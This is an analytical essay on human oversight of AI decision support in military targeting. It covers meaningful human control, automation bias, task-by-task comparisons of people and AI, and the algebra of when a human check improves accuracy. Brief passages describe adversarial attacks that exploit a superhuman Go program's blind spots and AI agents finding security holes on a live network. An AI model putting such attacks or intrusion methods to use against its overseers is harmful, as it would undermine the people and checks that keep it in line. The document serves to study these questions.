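# Human judgement in military AI decisions, and whether to enhance the people who exercise it

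## What it means to keep a human in the loop

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search satellite images for targets, rank the targets found and suggest which weapon to use on each. Most of this software is decision-support software, which analyses data and recommends an action that a person may accept or reject. That person is usually called "the human in the loop", the loop being the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. States agree that responsibility for these decisions rests with people and cannot pass to a machine, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. There is much less agreement on what the person must do.

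The best-known American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), and US commanders used it in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the number of targets struck at more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month. The article also reports former officials' view that the software largely worked, but that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up.

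If the rules require a person in the loop and that person is too slow, the options include slowing the machine, dropping the rule, or enhancing the person. Enhancement means drugs, brain stimulation, implants and other interventions intended to raise a healthy person's abilities.

### One strike, from image to damage report

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise in summer 2020 at Fort Liberty, a US Army base in North Carolina. A program scanned satellite pictures for possible targets, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps to confirm the choice. After they confirmed it, the system sent a message to a HIMARS, a wheeled rocket launcher. The corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of these exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) lists the steps the corps's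 soldiers rehearse: find possible targets, identify them, locate them, keep only the lawful ones, prioritise them, assign each to a firing unit, and fire.

Before any imagery comes in, a commander has set objectives and somebody has decided what the software should look for. At the detection stage, algorithms scan the imagery and highlight the parts that deserve an analyst's attention. She can easily reject a false detection, but a missed object is harder to catch because nothing draws her eye to it. She may also notice that the detector has got worse. Soldiers told Probasco of an algorithm that performed worse when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it.

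Identification is a separate matter. A highlighted shape may well be a tank, but a person needs other intelligence to judge whether it is hostile, in working order or, as at Fort Liberty, a hulk. At this stage, the person can ask for a second image, wait, or say no.

The software then helps turn the identified object into a proposal. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a Pentagon demonstration in which Maven converted an observed threat into a targeting workflow, weighed the available weapons and presented a commander with options. The commander can pick one, ask for others or drop the target, but is less likely to think of an option that isn't on the list. These lists are also being produced faster. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool built from software agents, which are programs that carry out several steps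 of a task by themselves.

Approval is the step that officials stress in public. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in a March 2026 post that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). But the approving officer receives a nearly finished product, with a place, a label and a weapon already specified. He can sign it, refuse it or send it back with a question. How far he can test it depends on whether he gets the underlying images or only a summary, and on how long he has.

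The next stage is release, when the order goes to the firing unit. Until the crew fires, anyone who learns that the information about the target was wrong can try to stop the strike, but nobody can call back a rocket in flight. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage from new images, and the system stores their findings. A person can still discover at this stage that the target was a mistake, which is too late for anyone who was there but may prevent another mistaken strike.

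### The three rules a strike must satisfy

The person who approves has to apply the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. Three of its rules govern targeting, and all three are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977).

- Distinction: attackers must tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at combatants and military objects.
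- Proportionality: they may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing what is feasible to verify the target, choosing a weapon and a time that reduce the harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Image recognition helps mainly with distinction, and only partly. It can correctly label a monument in a town square as a tank, but such a monument is ordinarily a civilian object. Proportionality is harder to hand over to software because it requires weighing lives against military gain, and there is no agreed way to compare them. Software can supply estimates for the comparison, but Dorsey (2025) argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* that attackers must exhaust the duties of constant care and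 precaution before and during the proportionality assessment. On that view, an officer who only checks a casualty estimate against a limit has skipped most of the work, because somebody should already have asked whether a smaller warhead or a different hour would spare people.

Militaries can use decision-support software and still keep a human in the loop. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely tied to the law of war, accepted that well-designed decision-support systems may reduce civilian harm. It added that the duty to comply with the law falls on the humans who use the system, and that they remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful.

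### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the weapon fires if that person does nothing. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without supervision.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action (US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, has nearly the same wording). A person may be on the loop or out of it. The weapon need not contain any AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon is distinctive because its user does not choose, or even know in advance, the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack (ICRC 2021). According to Blanchard and Bruun, the user of an autonomous weapon makes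 a general decision beforehand, for instance about types of target, and the weapon applies it to particular cases, whereas the user of a decision-support system makes the particular decision. States have debated autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and in November 2026 a conference in Geneva extended the talks by two years, Anews reported.

A system's category often depends on its settings rather than its hardware. One setting switches the American Patriot air-defence system between a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently.

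In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, would drop the loop terms altogether. He objects that whether a person is in or on the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, is in the loop if it covers driving the car, because she steers, but on the loop if it covers only keeping a distance, because the car brakes by itself and she watches. He finds the same ambiguity in a pilot who "calls plays" for uncrewed aircraft flying alongside.

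That is a fair complaint about careless use, but the terms can still be used to specify whether a machine needs a person's consent for a given action, such as releasing a particular weapon. DiNapoli's stronger objection is that they don't indicate how good that consent is.

### How approval becomes a formality

DiNapoli borrows an example from Article 36, a campaign group that works on weapons: an operator presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on, with no other information. She is in the loop but decides nothing. Real systems come fairly close to this. The US Army's C-RAM gun shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and an operator has very little time to certify the target. There may be little to deliberate about when a mortar round is in the air, but there is more when the target is an apartment block.

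Blanchard and Bruun warn that a decision-support system can become, in effect, an autonomous weapon whose operator passively approves its recommendations. Several things make this more likely. The system filters and ranks targets, so it influences which ones the operator considers. Faster decisions leave less time to check recommendations or receive new information. People are also prone to automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. When engineers connect the software directly to a weapon, there are fewer steps at which someone could object.

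Israel's Habsora ("the Gospel"), which recommends targets in Gaza, is their example of the risk. Humans formally authorise the strikes, but the system is reportedly geared to move quickly from recommendation to attack. DiNapoli quotes the Israeli military describing the goal as a full match between the machine's recommendation and the identification that humans make. There would be a full match if the machine were always right, but also if analysts approved every recommendation regardless, so a high approval rate doesn't show that the machine is accurate.

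The American figures raise a similar worry. According to Probasco, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Much of the work saved was surely clerical, since the older process involved collecting data and matching munitions by hand. But some of the handovers between people must also have given someone a chance to say that a target looked wrong. Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people split those decisions evenly, with one person making each, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

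### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" is a standard meant to add what the loop terms leave out. It requires that a person have enough understanding, time and authority to make a real decision about the use of force. The phrase entered international debate through a paper Article 36 wrote for a UN meeting of experts in 2014. States have never agreed on a definition, and the United States has repeatedly rejected those proposed. DiNapoli compares four versions, from Article 36, the ICRC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, a group that opposes autonomous weapons) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, a think tank in Washington).

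| Proposal | What the person must know | Time and power to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| ICRAC | The full situation in the target area, including changes since planning | Enough time to deliberate; a means to abort quickly |
| CNAS | Enough about target, weapon and context to ensure the action is lawful | No power to intervene; testing and training instead |
| Article 36 | The outcome sought, the technology and the context | Timely judgement and a potential for timely intervention |
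| ICRC | The weapon, its environment and how they interact | Supervision, an ability to intervene, and limits on targets, area and duration |

All four require knowledge, but they differ on whether someone must be able to intervene once an attack is under way. DiNapoli agrees with CNAS that this isn't necessary, because many states already use defensive weapons that leave little or no opportunity to intervene. He proposes a looser test, under which control is generally meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape" the system's outcomes. Designing and testing the system can count towards that.

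The dispute is over whether control beforehand can replace a veto at the moment of attack. It plausibly can for a gun that fires only at incoming shells, because the relevant facts hardly change after the engineers have finished their work. That is much less plausible for a strike on a house, because who is inside may change within minutes, and no test at the design stage will reveal that. DiNapoli's definition usefully covers the software that nominates targets, which Directive 3000.09 does not govern unless it is part of a weapon. But the definition is vague about how much understanding is enough.

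### What the person is for

Showing that human control is real does not show what anyone gains by it. DiNapoli cites a list by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price of nine roles that a human in the loop may play, including correcting errors, slowing the process down, taking the blame and keeping a job. For military decisions, most of the argument is about three claims: that people decide better than machines, that people catch machine errors, and that people can be responsible. Each claim can be true while the others are false, though they are easy to confuse.

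A person who judges less accurately than software can still improve its results by checking them. Suppose the software labels 95 out of 100 vehicles correctly, and an analyst working alone labels 85 correctly. If she corrects three of the software's five mistakes and changes nothing else, together they get 98 right. A better judge can also be a poor checker. A colonel who would weigh a single strike better than any program may approve the fortieth proposal of the day without examining it, and so miss any mistake in it.

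Responsibility for a decision does not depend on skill at catching errors. An officer who signs off on a strike can answer for it, and be punished, even if his signature has never changed an outcome. A technician might be very good at spotting errors but have no authority to stop anything, and it would then be unfair to blame her for what followed.

The person formally answerable for a failure may also not deserve the blame, because others helped cause it. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Federal investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, yet nobody who developed or deployed it faced any known consequences. DiNapoli uses the case to show that talk of keeping a human in the loop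 draws attention to the operator and away from the designer.

The claims call for different evidence. Testing whether people decide better requires giving people and machines the same task, and the answer may well vary with the task. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that targeting systems do not address the bigger question of whether more and faster strikes lead to victory at all. An analyst's score at recognising vehicles does not show who should answer that question.

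Testing whether people catch errors means comparing the software alone with the software plus a human checker. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* says that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations, but that is a requirement of the job and doesn't show that analysts can meet it. The claim that people can be responsible can't be established by experiment, because it rests on law, moral argument, and the facts about what the person knew and had the power to stop. More accurate software would weaken the case that people decide better, and might leave a checker few errors to find, but somebody would still have to answer for the strikes that went wrong.

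## Where people still outperform AI, task by task

Whether people decide better than machines varies a good deal between military jobs. The results also go out of date fast, and some figures still in circulation describe software from 2017 or 2020.

### Recognising objects in imagery

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to search drone footage with software, and sent the project's first algorithm to the Middle East that December. A week into combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

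Lawfare gives a less favourable account of the early Maven software. Special operators in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. They later found it somewhat useful with a contractor's help, and during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

Both accounts can be true, because "accuracy" can mean several things. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 patches of ground, 50 of which contain a vehicle. It finds 40 of the 50 vehicles (80%) but also flags 50 of the 950 empty patches, so more than half of its 90 alarms are false. An operator who sees only the alarms will reasonably conclude that the software doesn't work.

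The best-known comparison of Maven with people comes from the 18th Airborne Corps. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the corps's analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in snow.

Public sources make it hard to tell whether they still do. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's image analysis, and its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says the accuracy of Maven's models has improved "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". The agency is describing its own product, and nobody can compare its claim with the 84% without knowing which images and analysts it refers to. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants the government to adopt AI faster, treats as proven both monitoring known objects over time and change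 detection, which means spotting departures from how an area normally looks. It criticises American agencies for still relying mainly on people for this work. The criticism may be justified, but it concerns how ready the technology is, and a head-to-head score would be better evidence of whether people still outperform it.

Military imagery may be harder for computer vision than the images it is usually tested on. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, a speaker compares the intelligence task with face matching at airports, where the traveller's face fills about 80% of the picture. A military target takes up a tiny part of the image, and someone is trying to hide it.

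Accuracy per image also doesn't measure how many images get checked. An analyst who is right 84% of the time still misses every target in the images she doesn't open, so a less accurate detector that checks all of them may find more targets in total. This is a reason to use the software for searching, but it gives little reason to trust the software's label on any particular building.

### Flying and air combat

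In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged simulated dogfights between a program written by a small company, Heron Systems, and one experienced F-16 pilot wearing a virtual-reality headset. The program won 5–0, but the conditions suited it. The fights were at close range with guns only, the simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, and the program made the kind of head-on gun attacks that Air Force training rules forbid.

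DARPA and the Air Force then repeated the experiment with real aircraft. In 2023 AI programs flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, against a crewed F-16 over California, with safety pilots on board. Officials announced in April 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to take over during the dogfights, but did not disclose who had won. In mid-2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let an AI program from the German company Helsing fly a Gripen fighter in mock long-range combat against another Gripen, again with a pilot on board. These flights showed that AI can manoeuvre a real fighter against a human opponent, but without scores it is unclear which of the two is better at it.

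In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld, Loquercio and colleagues (2023) raced their program Swift against three human champions on an indoor course. Swift won 15 of 25 races and flew the fastest lap. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former league champions in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi, using one camera and an onboard computer.

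AI can beat the best human drone pilots on a course it has trained on, but Kaufmann and colleagues report that people still had some advantages. A human pilot who crashed could carry on if the drone still worked, while Swift, the AI system, had not been trained to recover. Swift also relied on the track looking as it had during training, so a change in lighting that a person would hardly notice could have made it fail. A battlefield changes more than a racetrack does, and the opponent causes some of those changes.

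### Cyber operations

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones, Jasper et al., 2025) compared how well ten professionals and several AI agents found security holes in the same live university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, outscoring nine of the ten professionals. It found nine genuine holes, and 82% of its reports were valid. Some versions of it cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a professional.

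One person still came first. Other agents did worse than most of the people, so the software built around a language model mattered a lot. The agents also raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with programs that require clicking through windows.

This comparison is better than most because everyone worked on the same real network. But it is small, and in a military operation an enemy would be trying to throw the intruder out. The result dates from December 2025, and developers have released considerably stronger models since, so the remaining human lead in a test like this may well have disappeared.

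### Forecasting world events

Commanders constantly have to forecast events, such as whether a unit will attack or a ceasefire will hold. Researchers can measure this skill by asking for probabilities in advance and scoring them against what happens. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone with one of the best records in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away.

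In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that people still forecast better than AI, and projected that AI would overtake its Pro Forecasters, a selected group of strong performers, by mid-2027. The gap closed much sooner. To measure it, Metaculus gives ten Pros and the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, the same questions about future events, and hides the Pros' answers from the bots. It combines each group's forecasts into a team forecast and scores one team against the other. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

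The bots scored between −8.9 and −20.0 in four seasons during 2024 and 2025. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Because the interval includes zero, the data don't show which team was better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the newest score as −0.26, which is again far too close to zero to show which team was better.

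Some details complicate the near-tie. In the spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, so they were still the better choice on a typical question, but when the bots won they often won by more. In the summer, four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. The bot team was also made up of the best bots, and Wilson found that a team of all 274 scored −12.08. An armed force that bought an average forecasting bot would therefore not come close to matching the Pros.

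On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, Hindustan Times reports. Hundreds of entrants had answered questions about topics such as oil prices and limits on data centres. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang built the winning AI in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The win is weaker evidence than the comparison with the Pros, because the people who enter the Cup may not be the best forecasters available, and with hundreds of entrants luck plays some part in who finishes first.

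Another test, ForecastBench, supports the same conclusion. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, built by Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute acknowledges that its human forecasts date from 2024 and that the statistical adjustment it uses to extend them becomes less reliable with time.

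Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* presses that point hard. The firm sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest here, but its objections are specific:

- The superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although in practice they work in teams, which do better.
- Many of the "market" questions could be answered from sports or climate records, and few resemble what decision-makers ask.
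- AI systems may be copying. An older model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that correlated 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

The complaint that the human baseline is old does not apply to the Metaculus results, because the Pros make new forecasts every season. Good Judgment cites Metaculus as evidence that people lead "by a large margin", but that margin has now disappeared.

The objection that AI systems copy market prices is harder to dismiss. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 527 ForecastBench entrants and found none that clearly beat the market price it had been given, after correcting for the number of entrants tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the company Vaticinus Research, found that superforecasters added far more information to the price than large language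 models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots) did, though it had only one round of human forecasts. The two analyses therefore disagree about how good the people were. Copying matters a good deal for military use, because there is no liquid market in whether a particular brigade will move tonight, and a system that does well by reading prices would have none to use.

Military decisions also tend to require conditional and causal forecasts. A staff officer wants to know what the enemy will do if her side destroys a bridge, which is a conditional question, and whether destroying it would be the cause, which is a harder question. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. The institute's experts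 think AI is still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but they have not finished their new benchmark. They also plan to test causal forecasts in a strategy game, where they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

It is also unclear whether people or AI forecast better over several years. The Cup covers only four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over longer periods, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check.

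### Changed terrain, decoys and stale records

Developers train an image detector by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on a set of pictures. This process does not distinguish the features that make something a tank from those that merely appear alongside tanks in the pictures, such as a dark shape on pale sand. The detector can use either kind and still be accurate while new pictures resemble the training pictures. In snow or forest, the accompanying features may be missing, and accuracy drops. Maven's training pictures came largely from deserts, which probably explains some of its trouble with snow.

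Research on everyday images suggests that this drop has become smaller. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa, Mitzkus and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on pictures altered in ways most of the models had not trained on, such as silhouettes and sketches. The best models, which had trained on far larger collections of images, equalled or beat the people on most of the sets. However, the people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, and an analyst normally gets longer. Results from sketches of everyday things also may not carry over to camouflaged launchers. Even so, machine vision no longer generally collapses when the picture changes.

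Decoys are a harder problem because an enemy designs them to cause mistakes. In a late-2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, soldiers and marines used an algorithm to identify an inflatable tank in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. That counted as a success in training, but in a war, mistaking an inflatable tank for a real one would mean the decoy had worked.

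In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which marines tried to reach a robot undetected. The robot had learned to detect people from footage of marines walking. Some marines somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them. A human sentry would presumably have noticed the box, but nobody ran the trial with a sentry. People also fall for decoys, and armies in the Second World War built inflatable tanks to fool photo interpreters.

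The best measurements of deliberate deception come from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues (2023) trained a program to exploit KataGo, which plays better than any person. The program won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into a type of position that KataGo misjudged, even though the program loses to human amateurs. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues (2024) tested defences, including the obvious one of training against the attack. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. High average skill therefore offers little protection against an opponent who can study the system for blind spots, as opponents at war have every reason to do.

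LLMs also make mistakes because their knowledge stops at the date of their training data. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, cites a benchmark on which models' performance fell by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice questions over four years as their data aged. Letting the models look up recent news reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

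Looking things up only helps if the record is current. If a database still lists a building as a barracks after a clinic has moved in, even a perfect detector will find the listed building and the strike will still be a mistake. A person working from the same database would make the same mistake unless she had another source. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* raises but does not settle the question of whether AI played a part in a US cruise missile strike on 28 February 2026. Any human advantage here comes from being able to phone someone who has seen the place.

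### Context, creativity and common sense

Parts of the claim that machines calculate while people understand context have now been tested, and the results support it less than one might expect. People who defend a human role often make this claim.

In imagery, context means recognising what something is and noticing when it is odd. Defense One (2025) reported that developers had to train Maven to look for specific things, and that it could not yet detect anomalies such as an enemy truck in an unexpected place or a weapons plant that had suddenly become busy. By August 2026 SCSP was calling change detection proven. Working out why a plant has become busy is a further step, and people are supposed to excel at it. No public head-to-head score for that step has been found among the Maven figures.

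Forecasting is a better test because many questions concern one-off events, which require a sense of how such things usually go. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, concedes that LLMs lack the tacit knowledge people acquire by living, but he now thinks this matters less than he once did. People often use judgement because proper analysis would take too long, and an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Preseen's system, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. He has a stake in the technology, but the Metaculus scores are consistent with his view. If human judgement gave a large advantage on short-range questions, the Pros should be winning by more than they are.

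In very unfamiliar situations, where the past is a poor guide, top human forecasters can go wrong in the same way as AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that both have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year, and the post counts that forecast among the failures. Both had probably started, as forecasters usually do, from how often such things had happened before.

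The claim that people are more creative than AI is mostly asserted, not tested. None of the comparisons above had people and machines devise plans of attack and scored the plans for originality. The only relevant detail is from 2020, when Heron's program used head-on attacks that a trained pilot would have avoided. These attacks could be seen as creative or as ignoring a safety rule, and the score doesn't show which description is right.

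People seem to have a large advantage in improvising together. Skillprint's *Which AI Collaborates Best with Humans* (2026) describes a test in which players joined by a virtual rope had to cross obstacles in a video game. Human teams won 84% of their games and AI teams won 14%, even though the AIs included leading models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. AI teams got worse as they grew from two members to four. Skillprint sells an evaluation platform, and only 25 of the games were all-human, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. It may not reflect teamwork, though, because LLMs may simply be bad at timing a character's movements. Scores for AIs playing alone would help separate the two explanations.

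### The argument for pairing people with AI

If people and machines are good at different things, it seems natural to combine them. Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, set out the reasoning behind this view in four steps:

1. People have valuable decision-making abilities that machines cannot and will not replicate.
2. Machines have valuable decision-making abilities that people cannot and will not replicate.
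3. The abilities of the two together exceed the abilities of either alone.
4. Therefore people and machines working together will outperform either working separately.

Hill and Gerras state the argument to reject it. They doubt the first step, but their main objection is to the fourth, and it holds even if the first three are true. A team can have an ability but no chance to use it. In intense fighting, they argue, sensors and uncrewed weapons will produce decisions faster than people can handle them, so people will become a bottleneck and look for ways to relieve it.

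Hill and Gerras describe three ways people may keep things moving while leaving the machine in control, even as everyone goes on saying that a human decides. People may bundle many small recommendations into one approval, so that they no longer know what they are approving. They may accept whatever the machine recommends. Or they may change the system's settings without permission, for example by letting it handle more decisions automatically. Hill and Gerras add that an AI designed to limit human risk might choose more compassionately than a person using an AI built only to advise. In support, they mention an experiment in which people judged job applicants to be less human when told that an algorithm had selected them.

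The logical point is sound, because the fourth step does not follow from the third. The rest is a prediction about how people will behave under pressure, which Hill and Gerras illustrate with a television comedy about a chocolate factory and officers' accounts from Gaza rather than a measured comparison. The prediction is persuasive for fast decisions, such as responding to a swarm of drones, but much less so for a strike on a building that analysts have watched for a week. The claim about compassion also assumes that somebody can specify in advance what a compassionate choice is, which is a large part of the difficulty.

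The first step also has problems, because "cannot and will not" is a prediction and AI can catch up quickly. In forecasting, Metaculus's Pros went from a clear lead in 2025 to a statistical tie in 2026. The case for pairing requires only that people and machines make different mistakes and that somebody can tell which of them is mistaken. There is some evidence for the first condition. Geirhos and colleagues found that even models as accurate as people tended to fail on different pictures than people did, and the man in the bushes whom Maven's algorithm detected is a small example from the field. Even so, a pair can do worse than the machine alone if the person overrules it when it is right.

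| Task | Current leader | Strength of evidence | Date of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying military objects in images | People in the last public comparison; unclear now | Weak: old figures, and newer claims from the agency itself | 2024 |
| Simulated close-range dogfight | AI | Moderate: 5–0, but one pilot and favourable conditions | August 2020 |
| Air combat in real aircraft | Unknown | None: test flights without published scores | 2023–2025 |
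| Drone racing on a familiar course | AI, narrowly | Moderate: few races, no changes to the course | 2023; April 2025 |
| Finding security holes in a network | AI ahead of most professionals, behind the best one | Moderate: ten people, one network, older models | December 2025 |
| Forecasting events a few months away | Too close to call | Strong: repeated live tests against fresh human forecasts | December 2026 |
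| Conditional forecasts ("if we do this, will they do that?") | Probably people | Weak: an older test and expert opinion | November 2026 |
| Forecasts over several years | Unknown | None: AI forecasters are too new | September 2026 |
| Seeing through decoys and deception | Probably people | Weak: anecdotes, and experiments in Go | 2023–2024 |
| Improvising in a team | People | Weak: a vendor's test with 25 all-human games | November 2026 |

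## When a human check makes an AI's decisions more accurate

A person who checks an AI's recommendations corrects some mistakes and adds others. The check makes the decisions more accurate if she corrects more than she adds. For a yes-or-no decision, when that happens can be worked out with one line of algebra.

### The break-even point

Suppose that software labels each vehicle in an image as military or civilian, and an analyst accepts or rejects every label. The result depends on these quantities:

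- e is the share of the software's labels that are wrong.
- c is the share of those wrong labels that the analyst corrects.
- f is the share of the correct labels that she wrongly rejects. Each such rejection is a false override.

If nobody checks, the error rate is e. If the analyst checks, some errors are wrong labels that she lets through, which come to e × (1 − c). The rest are correct labels that she spoils, which come to (1 − e) × f. The sum is smaller than e only if

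e × c > (1 − e) × f

If software is wrong 10% of the time, about 100 of every 1,000 labels it produces are wrong. An analyst who corrects half of them removes 50 errors, but she loses that gain if she also rejects 50 of the 900 correct labels. Her check therefore improves accuracy only if f, the share of correct labels she rejects, is below about 5.6%. If the software is wrong only 1% of the time, she removes 5 errors and has to reject fewer than 5 of the 990 correct labels, so f has to be below about 0.5%.

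| Software's error rate (e) | Limit on f if she corrects 50% of its errors | Limit on f if she corrects 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 10% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

As the software improves, an analyst can therefore start adding more errors than she removes, even if her own skill stays the same. Suppose she corrects half of the software's errors and wrongly rejects 3% of its correct labels. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, her checks lower the error rate to 7.7%. If a new version is wrong only 1% of the time, her checks raise the error rate to about 3.5%.

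Having an analyst check the software's labels improves accuracy only if more than half of her overrides are right. Telling her to be more suspicious won't necessarily achieve that, because she will reject more correct labels as well as more wrong ones. To tell them apart, she usually needs information the software didn't have, such as data from a second sensor or advice from a colleague who knows the place.

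If there are more than two possible labels, she may replace a wrong label with another wrong one, so c should count only the cases she ends up getting right. The condition also covers only the recommendations that reach her, so it leaves out anything the software missed.

The value of c is also likely to change as the software improves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review of research on automation bias, which found that people wrongly followed automation more often when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has just seen 200 correct labels in a row has little reason to study the next one closely. Better software can therefore lower c at the same time as it tightens the limit on f.

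### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far every error has counted the same, which is rarely true of strikes. Suppose that every recommendation is to attack something, and call the harm of hitting a wrong target W and the harm of passing up a genuine one M. The check then reduces total harm if

e × c × W > (1 − e) × f × M

An AI might recommend 1,000 strikes, 10 of them wrong. If an analyst stops five of the wrong strikes but also rejects 5% of the 990 correct recommendations, or about 50, the number of errors rises from 10 to about 55 and accuracy falls from 99% to 94.5%. Her check is still worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than about ten times as bad as a lost target, because she loses about ten genuine targets for each wrong strike she prevents. Many people would say a wrong strike is far worse than that if it hits an apartment block and the lost target is a parked lorry,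 particularly as the lorry may still be there the next day.

The weights can also make it better to rely on the machine. If a ship's defences correctly report an incoming missile and an officer rejects the report, the crew may die. The acceptable number of false overrides therefore varies from case to case, and software tests can't determine it, because W and M are judgements about what matters.

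In some cases, human and computer errors do about equal harm, so only the number of errors matters. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how F/A-18 fighters take off from American aircraft carriers. The pilots keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, the pilot should "attempt to remain out of the loop" while watching closely. Since a crash is just as bad either way, the Navy has good reason to prefer whichever of the two causes fewer crashes.

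### A wrong machine trusted and a right one rejected

Automation bias lowers c, because people accept recommendations they should correct. Algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, raises f. American air-defence crews have made deadly mistakes of both kinds.

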